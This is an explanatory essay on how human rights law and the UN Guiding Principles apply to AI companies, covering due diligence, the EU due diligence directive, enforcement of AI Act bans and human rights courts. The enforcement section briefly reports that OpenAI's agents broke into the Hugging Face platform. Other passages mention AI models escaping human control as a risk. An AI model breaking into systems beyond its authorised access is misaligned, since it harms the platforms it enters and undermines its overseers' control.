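The draft ban on predictive policing stops public authorities from using or obtaining crime scores, but a company could still write the scoring software and sell it abroad. Human rights treaties have a similar gap, because they bind states while private companies build most AI systems. Most attempts to close this gap start from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which contains 31 principles with commentary. The political scientist John Ruggie drafted the principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them.

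### Whether human rights law binds companies

Like Global Partners Digital, the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, writes as though human rights law binds companies in the same way as states. In its *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, it tells AI firms that they "must respect users' human rights", but in the next sentence it asks only for a "best effort" to uphold international standards.

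Most international lawyers would defend only the weaker claim that companies should respect human rights, not the claim that international law obliges them to. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights places its duties on "each State Party", and no company is a party. The Guiding Principles, which Bachelet's office cited for companies' responsibility to respect human rights, use "should" for companies and expressly create no new obligations in international law. Under the UN commentary on the principles, legal liability is mostly a matter for national law.

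In 2003 a group of UN experts had already approved stronger draft norms, which would have placed human rights duties directly on companies. Business groups and many governments objected, and a year later the UN's Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had no legal standing. Ruggie started work in 2005, and governments accepted his principles largely because they did not change the law.

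Letnar Cernic (2025) argues that the Guiding Principles have since become "the central binding instrument on business and human rights". People harmed by companies do rely on them, and legislators have copied parts of them into law, but it is the new law that binds the company, and only in the places where it applies. Some governments also seem to think the principles fall short. According to GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025), Cambodia called for "binding adherence" to the principles in a Human Rights Council debate on AI, and Colombia pointed to its part in talks on a binding instrument for business.

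Supporters of direct duties have a better argument in the Universal Declaration, whose preamble is addressed to "every organ of society". The Guiding Principles echo this phrase when they describe companies as "specialized organs of society". However, the Declaration is not a treaty, and its preamble calls on these organs only to "strive" to promote rights. International criminal law binds individuals, so an executive who knowingly helps a government torture prisoners may be committing a crime, but selling face recognition to an ordinary police force is very different from helping with torture.

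A campaigner can still safely say that governments have agreed to expect companies to respect human rights even where no law makes them.

### Protect, respect and remedy

The Guiding Principles have three parts, or pillars:

- *Protect*: states must protect people from abuses by companies. This restates the positive obligation that states already have under the treaties.
- *Respect*: companies should avoid harming people's rights and should deal with any harm in which they are involved.
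- *Remedy*: people whom a company harms should be able to get redress, whether from a court, a public complaints body or a procedure that the company runs itself.

A state breaches its duty if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress human rights abuse by private companies, but it is not automatically responsible for everything they do. In 2011 the United Nations wrote that human rights law did not generally require or forbid states to regulate what companies based in their territory do abroad.

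A company's own responsibility to respect human rights applies wherever it operates and goes beyond compliance with national law, so a developer cannot justify a sale by pointing out that the buyer's country permits it.

### The four steps of due diligence

Before a merger, a company carries out due diligence to find risks to itself. Human rights due diligence looks for risks to other people. It has four steps:

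1. *Identify*: the company works out whom a product could harm, and how. It does this before launch and again when the product, the customer or the political situation changes. It should consult the people at risk or, if it can't, independent experts.
2. *Act*: the company gives somebody the authority and the budget to prevent or reduce the harm.
3. *Track*: it checks whether the measures worked, using figures, complaints and the views of those affected.
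4. *Communicate*: it tells outsiders enough to judge its response, without endangering anyone or revealing legitimate commercial secrets. If its work carries severe risks, it should report on them formally.

Many AI developers pay testers to attack a model before release, which covers part of the first step. But those testers rarely know who the customers will be, and are not usually the people customers will use the model against.

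### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is connected to it.

| Connection | Example | What the company should do | Should it provide a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A developer rejects job applicants because its own software misreads their faces | Stop | Yes |
| It contributes to the harm | A developer trains a crime-prediction tool on arrest records that it knows are biased, and police detain the wrong people | Stop contributing, and use its influence to reduce the remaining harm | Yes, alone or with others |
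| Its product is directly linked to the harm | A police contractor uses a general-purpose model to score residents, against the developer's terms | Use its influence, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | No, though it may choose to help |

In the principles, this influence is called "leverage", the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can suspend a customer's account, but if it has handed over a copy of the software, it can do little except withhold updates.

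BSR, an organisation that advises companies on social responsibility, has applied the UN Guiding Principles to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* bases the appropriate action on a company's connection to the harm and its leverage. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* maps how different companies in the industry are connected to possible harms and proposes what each could do.

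Companies have a reason to say that they are only linked to a harm, since they then owe no remedy. In 2017 a group of large banks argued that a lender is normally only linked to what its customers do. Ruggie disagreed, and wrote that whether a company is contributing to a harm or only linked to it depends on how far the company enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and how good its precautions were. On that view, the developer begins to contribute to the harm if it leaves the police contractor's account open after a newspaper exposes the contractor.

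### Why irreversible harm comes first

A company with hundreds of customers cannot deal with every problem at once. Under Principle 24, it should start with the most severe harms, or those that will become irremediable if it waits. The United Nations commentary judges severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (whether anyone can put it right).

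Suppose a developer has only enough staff to investigate one of three complaints this month. Its translation app makes embarrassing mistakes for 2 million users, its welfare software has underpaid 10,000 people by €50 each, and its crime-prediction tool has led police to detain 40 innocent people. The app affects the most people, but the harm is trivial. The welfare office can pay the missing money later, although that will not undo the harm to a family that went without food for a few days. Nobody can give the detained people back their time in a cell, so the company should investigate the detentions first.

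The ranking makes sense because a company that delays acting on an irreversible harm may lose its only chance to prevent it, while it can still compensate people for a reversible harm afterwards.

Corporate risk registers often multiply the size of a loss by its probability, and count only losses to the company. Principle 24 doesn't mention probability, so it gives the developer of an advanced model a reason to worry about the model escaping human control, even if that is unlikely. But a company can't address every remote possibility of disaster, and the principles don't specify how remote a danger must be before a company may set it aside.

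### A police force asks for a lie detector and a list of future criminals

A developer might sell software that monitors drivers' faces and sounds an alarm when they start to fall asleep. A police force might then ask it for a new product that would detect when a suspect is frightened or lying, and another that would score every resident's risk of committing a violent crime.

The developer should begin by finding out whom the interview tool could harm. Autistic suspects may be at particular risk if their expressions differ from those in the training data, and a false reading could lead detectives to pursue an innocent person. Defence lawyers and people whom the police have questioned could tell the developer how officers are likely to treat a reading. The developer should also consider the harm the tool could do if it worked perfectly, since software that reliably revealed what suspects were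 thinking would threaten their right not to incriminate themselves, and probably their freedom of thought.

Redesign is the right response if the developer can remove the harmful feature and still meet the customer's legitimate need. If the police want the residents' scores mainly to plan shifts, the developer can offer a forecast of emergency calls that uses no names or addresses. Google did something similar in 2019 with a tool for recognising celebrities in videos. After an assessment by BSR, it restricted the tool to approved customers and a limited list of celebrities, who could opt out.

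The developer should refuse the sale if the product has acceptable uses but the customer will not keep to them. Its leverage is greatest before it signs, when it can demand records of every search, a right to inspect them and a right to switch the system off. If the police reject those terms, the developer will have no way to prevent misuse. Microsoft said in 2019 that it had turned down a Californian police force that wanted to run face recognition on everyone its officers pulled over. The company had concluded that innocent women and people from minorities would be held for questioning disproportionately often.

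Ending the product is appropriate if no customer could use it without violating people's rights. The interview tool is the clearer candidate. If ARTICLE 19 is right that the science behind emotion recognition is discredited, any police force that used the tool would be acting on meaningless results. A tool that did work would be worse for people's rights. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features that inferred emotional states from its face-analysis service, partly because scientists do not agree on what emotions are.

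Ending a product that customers already depend on is harder. Suppose the developer has sold the scoring tool to five police forces, and one of them uses it only to decide which threatened women need an emergency phone. Under Principle 19, the developer should consider whether withdrawing the tool would harm people, so it may have to keep supporting that force until the force finds a replacement. The developer should also help provide a remedy for anyone the other forces detained because of a score, for instance by giving the scores to defence lawyers.

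Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids companies to sell software for inferring emotions at work or in education, but not in police interviews. A developer can therefore decide, after due diligence, not to sell a product that the law allows. That decision does not bind competitors, who may still sell the police the same tool. Developers who agreed among themselves not to sell it might break competition law. A ban solves this problem because it applies to every seller.

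### What the UN's experts want excluded

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), applied the Guiding Principles to organisations that buy and use AI. Its members are independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints, and they received written submissions from more than 75 governments, companies, civil society groups and academics. They concluded that some AI systems are "fundamentally incompatible with human rights", and called for urgent international work on a set of red lines covering:

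- remote real-time facial recognition;
- mass surveillance;
- predictive policing;
- social scoring;
- other practices incompatible with human rights.

The Working Group went further on face recognition than Bachelet's office, which had asked for a moratorium. But it did not test each use on its list for necessity and proportionality, so a legislator who cites the list must still do so. The list would help the developer explain why it will not score residents. It does not mention emotion recognition, which would have to come under the last, open-ended item.

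The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights also complained that current legislation sets no absolute limits. This is hard to reconcile with its observation that the EU AI Act bans certain systems. Its example suggests the narrower and fairer complaint that an organisation can complete the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment without any clear rule about which results should stop it from going ahead. The group also objected that the Act lets companies export systems that are banned inside the EU.

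Much of the group's advice concerns companies that blame one another. Spain's data protection authority fined the national football league for allegedly failing to assess the risks before stadiums introduced biometric identification. The league replied that it was not the one processing the data. In the United Nations press release about the report, *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, the experts said that businesses "cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities". They also suggested that small buyers work together, because a single shop or clinic has little influence over a large AI developer.

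The Working Group dealt mainly with AI systems built for particular tasks and did not directly cover the development of AI. Developers of general-purpose models therefore have to find guidance in other sources.

### The B-Tech list of rights at risk from generative AI

The UN human rights office set up its B-Tech Project in 2019 to apply the Guiding Principles to technology companies. In 2023 the project published a taxonomy of human rights risks from generative AI. Its examples fall into ten categories: physical and psychological harm, discrimination, privacy, property, freedom of thought, expression, public affairs, work, children's rights, and culture and science (Roehrl, 2024, *Human rights based principles for AI governance and business*).

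A developer can use the taxonomy as a checklist for the first step of due diligence. A model that makes fake nudes, for instance, threatens privacy and psychological health, and may also be discriminatory because most of the victims are women. A company that looked only for catastrophic risks would probably miss these harms. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* says that the B-Tech project's approach also covers suppliers of AI knowledge and resources and the organisations that use the finished system.

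But the taxonomy contains no threshold at which a company must withdraw a model. Nearly every general-purpose model creates some risk in most of the ten categories, so a long list of risks does not by itself justify a ban. Someone still has to judge how severe each risk is and whether anything would reduce it.

A list of individual rights may also miss changes to society as a whole. Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that Richard Ringfield of BSR raised this problem at a panel in June 2025, giving education and employment as examples. Jhalak Kakkar, of the Centre for Communication Governance in India, replied that lawyers are already reinterpreting rights such as privacy to protect groups. That would help with the crowd in the square, but it is less clear that anyone's rights are violated when a whole profession slowly disappears because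 employers prefer software.

### What companies have to do by law

UN officials can appeal to companies, as Türk has done in a letter to AI developers, but only legislators, regulators or customers can compel them to act.

The most ambitious law is the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. The European Commission says it aims to make companies identify and address harm to human rights and the environment, inside and outside Europe. It entered into force in July 2024, but the EU delayed it in 2025, then delayed it again and weakened it in 2026 through *Directive (EU) 2026/470*. *Omnibus I package*, by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, compares the thresholds and dates. *Omnibus 1 directive comes into force*, on the German government site CSR in Deutschland, covers fines and liability.

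| | Original directive | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From July 2029 |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | Capped at 3% of worldwide turnover |
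| Liability to victims under EU-wide rules | Yes | No |

The directive does not yet require AI companies to do anything. From 2029 it will cover non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU, which should include Google and Microsoft. It will not cover a small firm that sells crime-prediction software, however dangerous the product. The Guiding Principles, by contrast, apply to companies of every size, and under them a small company should take more precautions if it can do severe harm.

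The directive also covers little of what customers do with a product. It includes downstream partners only if they distribute, transport or store the product on the company's behalf. A police force that runs the software does none of these things, so a lawyer would probably have to argue that the harm came from the developer's own design work.

The directive sets priorities slightly differently from Principle 24. According to a European Parliament summary, companies must carry out an in-depth assessment where harm is most likely *and* most severe. If several areas rank equally, they may start with their direct business partners. This is practical for a manufacturer with thousands of suppliers, but it gives less weight to unlikely disasters.

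In *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, Rühl (2026) urges national governments to make companies liable to victims anyway, and to ensure that victims can sue effectively in European courts. Governments remain free to do so. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out "vigilance" plans, and companies that fail to do so can be liable for the resulting harm.

There is, however, political pressure to weaken the EU's due diligence directive. *By invitation only* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that Transparency International's EU office accused the Commission of deferring to American and selected business interests while presenting the cuts as relief for small firms. The EU has also promised the United States that the directive will not unduly restrict transatlantic trade, and new Chinese rules limit the supply-chain information that companies need to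 comply with it (García Esteban, 2026, *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*).

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises recommend similar due diligence and provide a complaint procedure. The guidelines are voluntary for companies, but every government that adheres to them must run a National Contact Point, an office that receives complaints. A campaign group can complain on behalf of the people affected. If the office thinks the complaint deserves further examination, it offers to mediate. If mediation fails, it publishes a statement, but it cannot impose fines. The UN Working Group reported in 2025 that the OECD was also preparing guidance on due diligence for AI.

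In 2013 Privacy International and other groups made such a complaint in Britain against Gamma International, whose spyware had allegedly helped Bahrain to watch activists. The British contact point could not confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it found that the company had no adequate human rights policy or due diligence and recommended that it adopt them. These findings would embarrass a company that cares about its reputation, but one that sells spyware to governments may not care much.

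Public buyers can do more because they can refuse to buy a system. Chile uses standard tender terms to ask AI suppliers for statistical measures of fairness, bias analyses and extra data protection, according to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights. The EU drew up model contract clauses in 2023. A police force could refuse to buy face recognition unless the vendor disclosed its error rates for each ethnic group.

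If the vendor breaks its promise, the police can enforce the contract, but a person whom the software misidentifies usually cannot, because they are not a party to it. Procurement rules therefore work best when the buyer wants to protect people, which is least certain when the buyer is using the software to watch them. The Working Group also found that officials often lack the time and skill to question vendors' claims, and that they have few suppliers to choose from.

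### Whether due diligence becomes paperwork

AI companies carry out some human rights due diligence, though outsiders can check little of it. Alexandria Walden of Google told the June 2025 panel that the company's board reviews human rights risks and that its AI principles build on the Guiding Principles, but added that Google was not "doing it perfectly". Elina Thorström of the telecoms group Telenor described a process that considers human rights along with security and privacy. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and only from firms willing to discuss the subject in public.

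Many of the businesses that the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights consulted were still in the early stages of identifying the effects of the AI they buy and use. The Global Network Initiative recommends that companies publish their findings, but they seem to rarely publish full assessments of particular AI products. Google, for example, released a summary of BSR's assessment of its celebrity recognition tool.

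Outsiders sometimes find problems that a company's own process has missed. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services the following month. The company used its leverage as the Guiding Principles recommend, but only after the press report.

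In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business criticizes a "persistent gap between corporate AI ethics commitments and verifiable practice". It argues that self-regulation is not enough for the most consequential systems and calls for binding rules on independent audits and on disclosing risks before deployment.

Voluntary due diligence can easily become mere paperwork. The company chooses the assessor, decides what to examine and edits what the public sees. It may start the assessment after announcing the launch date. The finished report can list dozens of consultations without showing that any of them changed a decision. Refusing a sale or removing a feature is stronger evidence of serious due diligence, because it costs the company money.

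At the June 2025 panel, Kakkar partly defended weak enforcement, suggesting that a company may look harder for problems if finding one does not automatically bring bad consequences. This is plausible, since engineers write less freely when they expect a court to read their notes. But an honest internal report helps detainees only if the company acts on it. Even Google's representative supported regulation of high-risk AI and, according to Digital Watch, acknowledged that voluntary efforts may not be enough.

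Compulsory due diligence would not necessarily solve the problem, because a company that can be fined for a missing document will produce one even if the assessment behind it is poor. Legislators could preserve some of the honesty Kakkar wants by penalising companies for failing to look for harms or ignoring those they find, but not for finding them. A regulator could read the full assessment while the public gets a summary. The Working Group would also shift the burden of proof in disputes over AI harms from victims to businesses and public authorities. The developer would then have to show what it knew about the crime scores before the police used them, and how it acted on that knowledge.

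## Who can enforce a human-rights ban, and against whom

Someone who thinks a police force or developer has violated a human-rights ban needs a body that will hear the complaint. A national judge can order surveillance cameras in a public square to be switched off, while the UN Human Rights Council can only ask the government to reconsider.

| Body | Who can start a case | Against whom | What it can order | Do they obey? |
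|---|---|---|---|---|
| National courts | People the system affects and, in some countries, campaign groups | Public authorities, and companies that break national law | An end to the practice, damages | Usually |
| Regulators under the EU AI Act | Anyone may complain | Companies and public bodies | Withdrawal of the system, fines | Too early to say |
| European Court of Human Rights | Victims who have already tried the national courts | 46 states | Compensation, and the state must also fix the problem | Usually, but often slowly |
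| UN Human Rights Committee | Victims, if their state accepts complaints | States | Nothing binding | Often not |
| UN Human Rights Council | Mostly other governments | States | Nothing binding | Often not |

### National courts

A Dutch court has gone further than British courts in ruling against an automated system. The System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined government records on people's work, benefits, taxes and housing to flag those who seemed likely to commit fraud. Officials used it in poor neighbourhoods. Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, largely because outsiders could not check how the system picked people. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

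Dutch law made this easier because groups can sue in the public interest and the constitution requires judges to set aside a statute that conflicts with a binding treaty. British judges can quash a police policy, but if an Act of Parliament violates the Convention, they can only declare the violation and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

Governments generally obey independent courts, but sometimes they find another way to do much the same thing. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that lets public bodies and some companies pool data to fight fraud and organised crime.

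### Companies that have lost in court

In November 2025 Volker Türk said that courts in Brazil, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Colombia had recently found that companies can be accountable for human rights abuses, according to UN News' *UN rights chief*. He linked the cases to companies' operations, supply chains and environmental practices, and did not mention any case about AI.

The best-known judgments concern industries older than AI. In June 2024 a Florida jury found the banana company Chiquita liable for killings by a Colombian paramilitary group it had paid. In November 2025 the High Court in London held the mining company BHP liable for the collapse of a dam in Brazil that killed 19 people. The claimants relied on Colombian law in the first case and Brazilian law in the second, not on a human rights treaty.

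The nearest case to AI surveillance concerns spyware. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus software had broken into the phones of about 1,400 WhatsApp users. An American judge found NSO liable under anti-hacking laws in December 2024 and ordered it in October 2025 to stop targeting WhatsApp. The claimant was a company with plenty of money for lawyers, and the journalists and activists whose phones NSO's customers had read were not parties.

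No court seems to have ordered an AI developer to pay for violating human rights as such yet. Claimants have made some progress with discrimination law. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let older job applicants sue the software company Workday as a group over tools that they say screened them out. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether Workday was liable.

Fines work best against a company that has assets or business in the country imposing them. Clearview AI, an American firm, copied billions of photographs from the internet and sells police a search engine for faces. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total for privacy violations. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that these authorities have jurisdiction over it, and has apparently paid little or nothing.

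### The enforcement record of Article 5

Building a face-recognition database the way Clearview did now also violates Article 5 of the AI Act. The maximum fine for breaking any of the article's prohibitions is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined €7 billion. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a company that sells crime-prediction software and has a turnover of €20 million risks a fine of at most €1.4 million.

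Police forces that break the EU AI Act's prohibitions may face no fine, because the Act lets each member state decide whether regulators can fine public authorities at all. This is a serious gap, since the prohibitions include live face recognition by police. A regulator or court can still order a force to stop.

Anyone may complain to a regulator under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, without showing that the system harmed them. That helps campaigners, since people often don't know that software has profiled them. But the Act gives victims no right to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on liability for AI.

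Most of this enforcement depends on national authorities, which governments have been slow to set up. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a single contact point for enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission they had one. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports this figure, citing a European Parliament briefing.

Denmark was the first to pass an enforcement law, in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. The Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) enforces the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, collecting faces for databases, and reading emotions at work or school, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis*. The data protection authority handles crime prediction and biometric categorisation,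 and the courts' administration also has a supervisory role. The law, in the text published by Retsinformation, also lets the authorities temporarily ban the supply of a system they think could pose a risk, for as long as they need to examine it, so in effect they need no proof of harm.

In September 2026 the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, including some in telemarketing (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing is a sensible place to look for software that infers employees' or customers' emotions. No authority in the EU appears to have announced a fine under Article 5, although the power to impose one has existed since August 2025.

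The bans may be working even if no enforcement cases are on record. Companies may have withdrawn products to avoid a fine, and nobody counts the systems that vendors decided not to sell. But complaints will also produce no cases in a country that has no working authority to handle them.

A Danish oversight body shut down an AI system at PET, the police intelligence service, because of security problems, as Støyva (2026) reported in *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste*. We can learn little about Article 5 from a closure made for that reason, and national security systems are exempt from Article 5 anyway. But the case shows that a government can give an oversight body the power to close a system inside an intelligence service.

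Enforcement has moved faster against the developers of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

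By October, the incidents at AI laboratories had become the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, according to Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). So the first prominent case under the Act concerns the duties on general-purpose models, not any of the ten prohibitions. The Commission's unit for evaluating these models had 36 staff when it gained its powers (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

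### Regional human rights courts

A person who loses in the national courts of a Council of Europe country has four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights. The applicant must normally be a victim of the violation, which makes it hard to bring a case before the harm has happened. The respondent must be a state, so a complaint about a developer has to rely on the state's positive obligation to regulate that developer.

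Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind the state that loses. The judges can award compensation, and a committee of governments then checks that the state also changes the law or practice that caused the violation. Britain lost *S. and Marper*, a case about fingerprints and DNA, in 2008. Parliament did not pass a new law until 2012, but the police then destroyed more than 1.7 million DNA profiles, and no UN body has ever forced a deletion on that scale.

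Many states take longer to comply, and at the end of 2024 governments had yet to fully carry out nearly 4,000 of the court's judgments. Russia no longer tries to comply. The Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia then passed a law against carrying out later judgments, including the one Nikolay Glukhin won in 2023.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has similar powers over about twenty countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. In a judgment published in 2024, it ordered Colombia to bring its intelligence laws into line with human rights standards after the country's security services spied on a group of lawyers for years. The United States signed the treaty that court enforces in 1977 but never ratified it. Asia has no regional human rights court.

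### The UN Human Rights Committee

The Human Rights Committee's 18 experts review reports from every state party to the ICCPR. They can also hear an individual's complaint, but only against a state that has accepted a separate treaty, the First Optional Protocol, as more than 110 states have. The complainant must be a victim of the alleged violation and must first have tried the national courts.

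The Committee publishes its "views" on complaints and, if it finds a violation, says how the state should remedy it, but it cannot order the state to do so. It says that states must consider its views in good faith, but many governments treat them as advice. Within months of the *Toonen* decision, Australia passed a federal law that overrode Tasmania's ban on gay sex. Belarus executed several prisoners while the Committee was still considering their complaints, and in 2022 it withdrew from the protocol that allows such complaints.

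For AI, the Committee's views are probably most useful as an argument in national courts. A judge in Seoul ruling on face recognition, for instance, has no regional court to follow and might well be interested in how the Committee interprets Article 17.

### Where the leading AI states stand

| State | ICCPR | Individual complaints to the Committee | Regional human rights court |
|---|---|---|---|
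| United States | Ratified 1992, with reservations | No | None |
| China | Signed 1998, not ratified | No | None |
| United Kingdom | Ratified 1976 | No | European Court |
| France | Joined 1980 | Yes | European Court |
| Canada | Joined 1976 | Yes | None |
| Japan | Ratified 1979 | No | None |
| South Korea | Joined 1990 | Yes | None |

China has signed but not ratified the ICCPR, so it must not defeat the treaty's purpose but does not have to comply with its terms. It has ratified other human rights treaties, including those on torture and on economic and social rights. A person in Shanghai cannot bring an international complaint under any of them, because China, like the United States, has not accepted individual complaints under any UN human rights treaty.

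The American reservations cover matters such as the death penalty and hate speech, but not privacy, so Article 17 binds the United States internationally. The bigger obstacle is a declaration that the Covenant's main articles are "not self-executing", which means that people can't rely on them directly in American courts unless Congress passes a law allowing it. In practice, a claimant has to use the Constitution or an ordinary statute. The United States also maintains, though the Human Rights Committee disagrees, that the Covenant protects only people on US territory. On the American view, someone in Nairobi harmed by a Californian model has no rights under the Covenant against the US government.

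The United States also disengaged from the Human Rights Council's work in 2025, accusing the Council of bias against Israel, and joined Russia in opposing Türk's second term as High Commissioner, according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). It has stopped cooperating with the Universal Periodic Review, in which every UN member answers other governments' questions about its human rights record. *HRC63* (2026), by the Geneva campaign group International Service for Human Rights, lists the United States and Nicaragua as persistent non-cooperators.

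The US departure from the UN Human Rights Council changes little legally. The Council could never have ordered the United States to ban anything, and leaving it does not affect a state's duties under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). The Covenant has no withdrawal clause, and the Human Rights Committee holds that no party can leave it. The political loss is larger, because American support was one reason to take the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI seriously. The Council will now make any decisions about advanced AI without the government that could most easily impose a ban on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

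Someone who wants to ban an AI use must therefore rely on national law and access to markets. If the EU forbids a product, an American company must keep it out of Europe or risk a fine, and a large company with European customers has much more to lose than Clearview. Such a ban works for cameras in a European square but works badly for a model that might escape, because the danger begins when a company trains and tests the model, perhaps in Texas, before offering it to anyone in Europe.

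### What the Human Rights Council did in 2026

The UN Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights at its session of 7 September to 7 October 2026. An earlier resolution, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), covered digital technology in general. Both passed without a vote.

Bangladesh and other countries of the Global South led the work on the new resolution, as Velez (2026) recounts in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, an article for the International Commission of Jurists. The resolution states that technical capacity should not be concentrated in the hands of a few. It recognises that AI affects economic, social and cultural rights and can harm the environment, and that countries and populations have adopted the technology unevenly. These are reasonable concerns for governments whose citizens use foreign-owned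 AI, but they do not amount to a list of forbidden systems.

ISHR welcomed much of this but regretted that the text does not deal sufficiently with AI surveillance or with freedom of assembly and association. Those freedoms are the ones at stake in the square, and the ones on which human rights lawyers have the most case law. The text may fall short here because a resolution that passes without a vote has to be acceptable even to governments that watch demonstrators.

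Türk had asked for much more. At the opening of the session, the High Commissioner called for red lines and independent verification of AI safety, while governments brought competing proposals, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). He addressed the call for red lines to the countries that host AI companies and those in their supply chains, but the most important host country was not taking part.

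The Council can follow up a resolution by appointing experts, commissioning reports and holding debates, but it has less money for this than before. ISHR says the UN's financial crisis has already cut reporting and resources for its independent experts, affecting about one in four of those who work on a theme rather than a country. Individuals and groups can also use the Council's confidential complaint procedure to report consistent patterns of gross violations. This year the Council closed a case against Tajikistan without publishing the outcome. It was the first case under this procedure to reach the full Council since 2014.

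### Decades of law against surveillance

A sceptic can object that human rights law has already failed to prevent mass surveillance. The right to privacy in Article 17 of the ICCPR has been in force since 1976, yet in 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the US National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. If the law could not stop that, it is unlikely to stop governments from using AI, which makes surveillance cheaper.

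The objection is partly right, but it overstates what the law forbids. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's mass interception of communications lacked proper safeguards, but it accepted that states may intercept in bulk with such safeguards in place. In the judges' opinion, then, much of the surveillance that has survived is lawful. This is an argument for red lines, because a specific ban would be harder to satisfy by improving procedures.

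International human rights law has had some effect. The Human Rights Committee criticised American surveillance programmes in 2014, and Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records the following year. Shortly before Congress acted, an American appeals court had ruled that the collection went beyond what Congress had authorised, and the ruling probably influenced Congress more than the Committee's opinion did. But in 2024 Congress renewed the power to collect foreigners' communications, which the Committee had also criticised.

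Research on compliance gives some support to both sides. In 2002 Oona Hathaway, an American law professor, compared the records of 166 countries and found that those that had ratified human rights treaties often behaved no better than those that had not. In 2009 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that treaties help mainly in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where citizens have both a reason to use them and some chance of success. Her finding suggests that a treaty is less likely to change what China does, because China is a stable dictatorship.

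Proponents of the human rights approach reply that a treaty based on catastrophe thresholds would have the same problem and several more, while human rights law at least already has working courts. Such a treaty would need the consent of the United States and China, neither of which signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing. It would also need inspectors with access to data centres and training records, who do not yet exist. Even established nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. States then negotiated stronger inspection powers, which some governments still have not accepted.

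This is a good answer to proposals to replace human rights law with a new treaty. It is less persuasive about frontier developers, because the courts now open mostly have no jurisdiction over the governments that host those developers. A state also has little reason to insist that a rival stop spying on its own citizens, because it gets little direct benefit if the rival does. But if a model that escapes from a Chinese laboratory could do damage in America, and vice versa, each government has a selfish reason to want inspectors in the other's data centres, and might accept inspectors in its own in exchange.

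## Whether the right to life obliges states to prevent loss of control

Some lawyers argue that states already have a legal duty to prevent a loss of control over AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, give the fullest version of this argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They argue that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. If they are right, a state that has ratified the ICCPR and lets a company train such a model without oversight is already violating the treaty.

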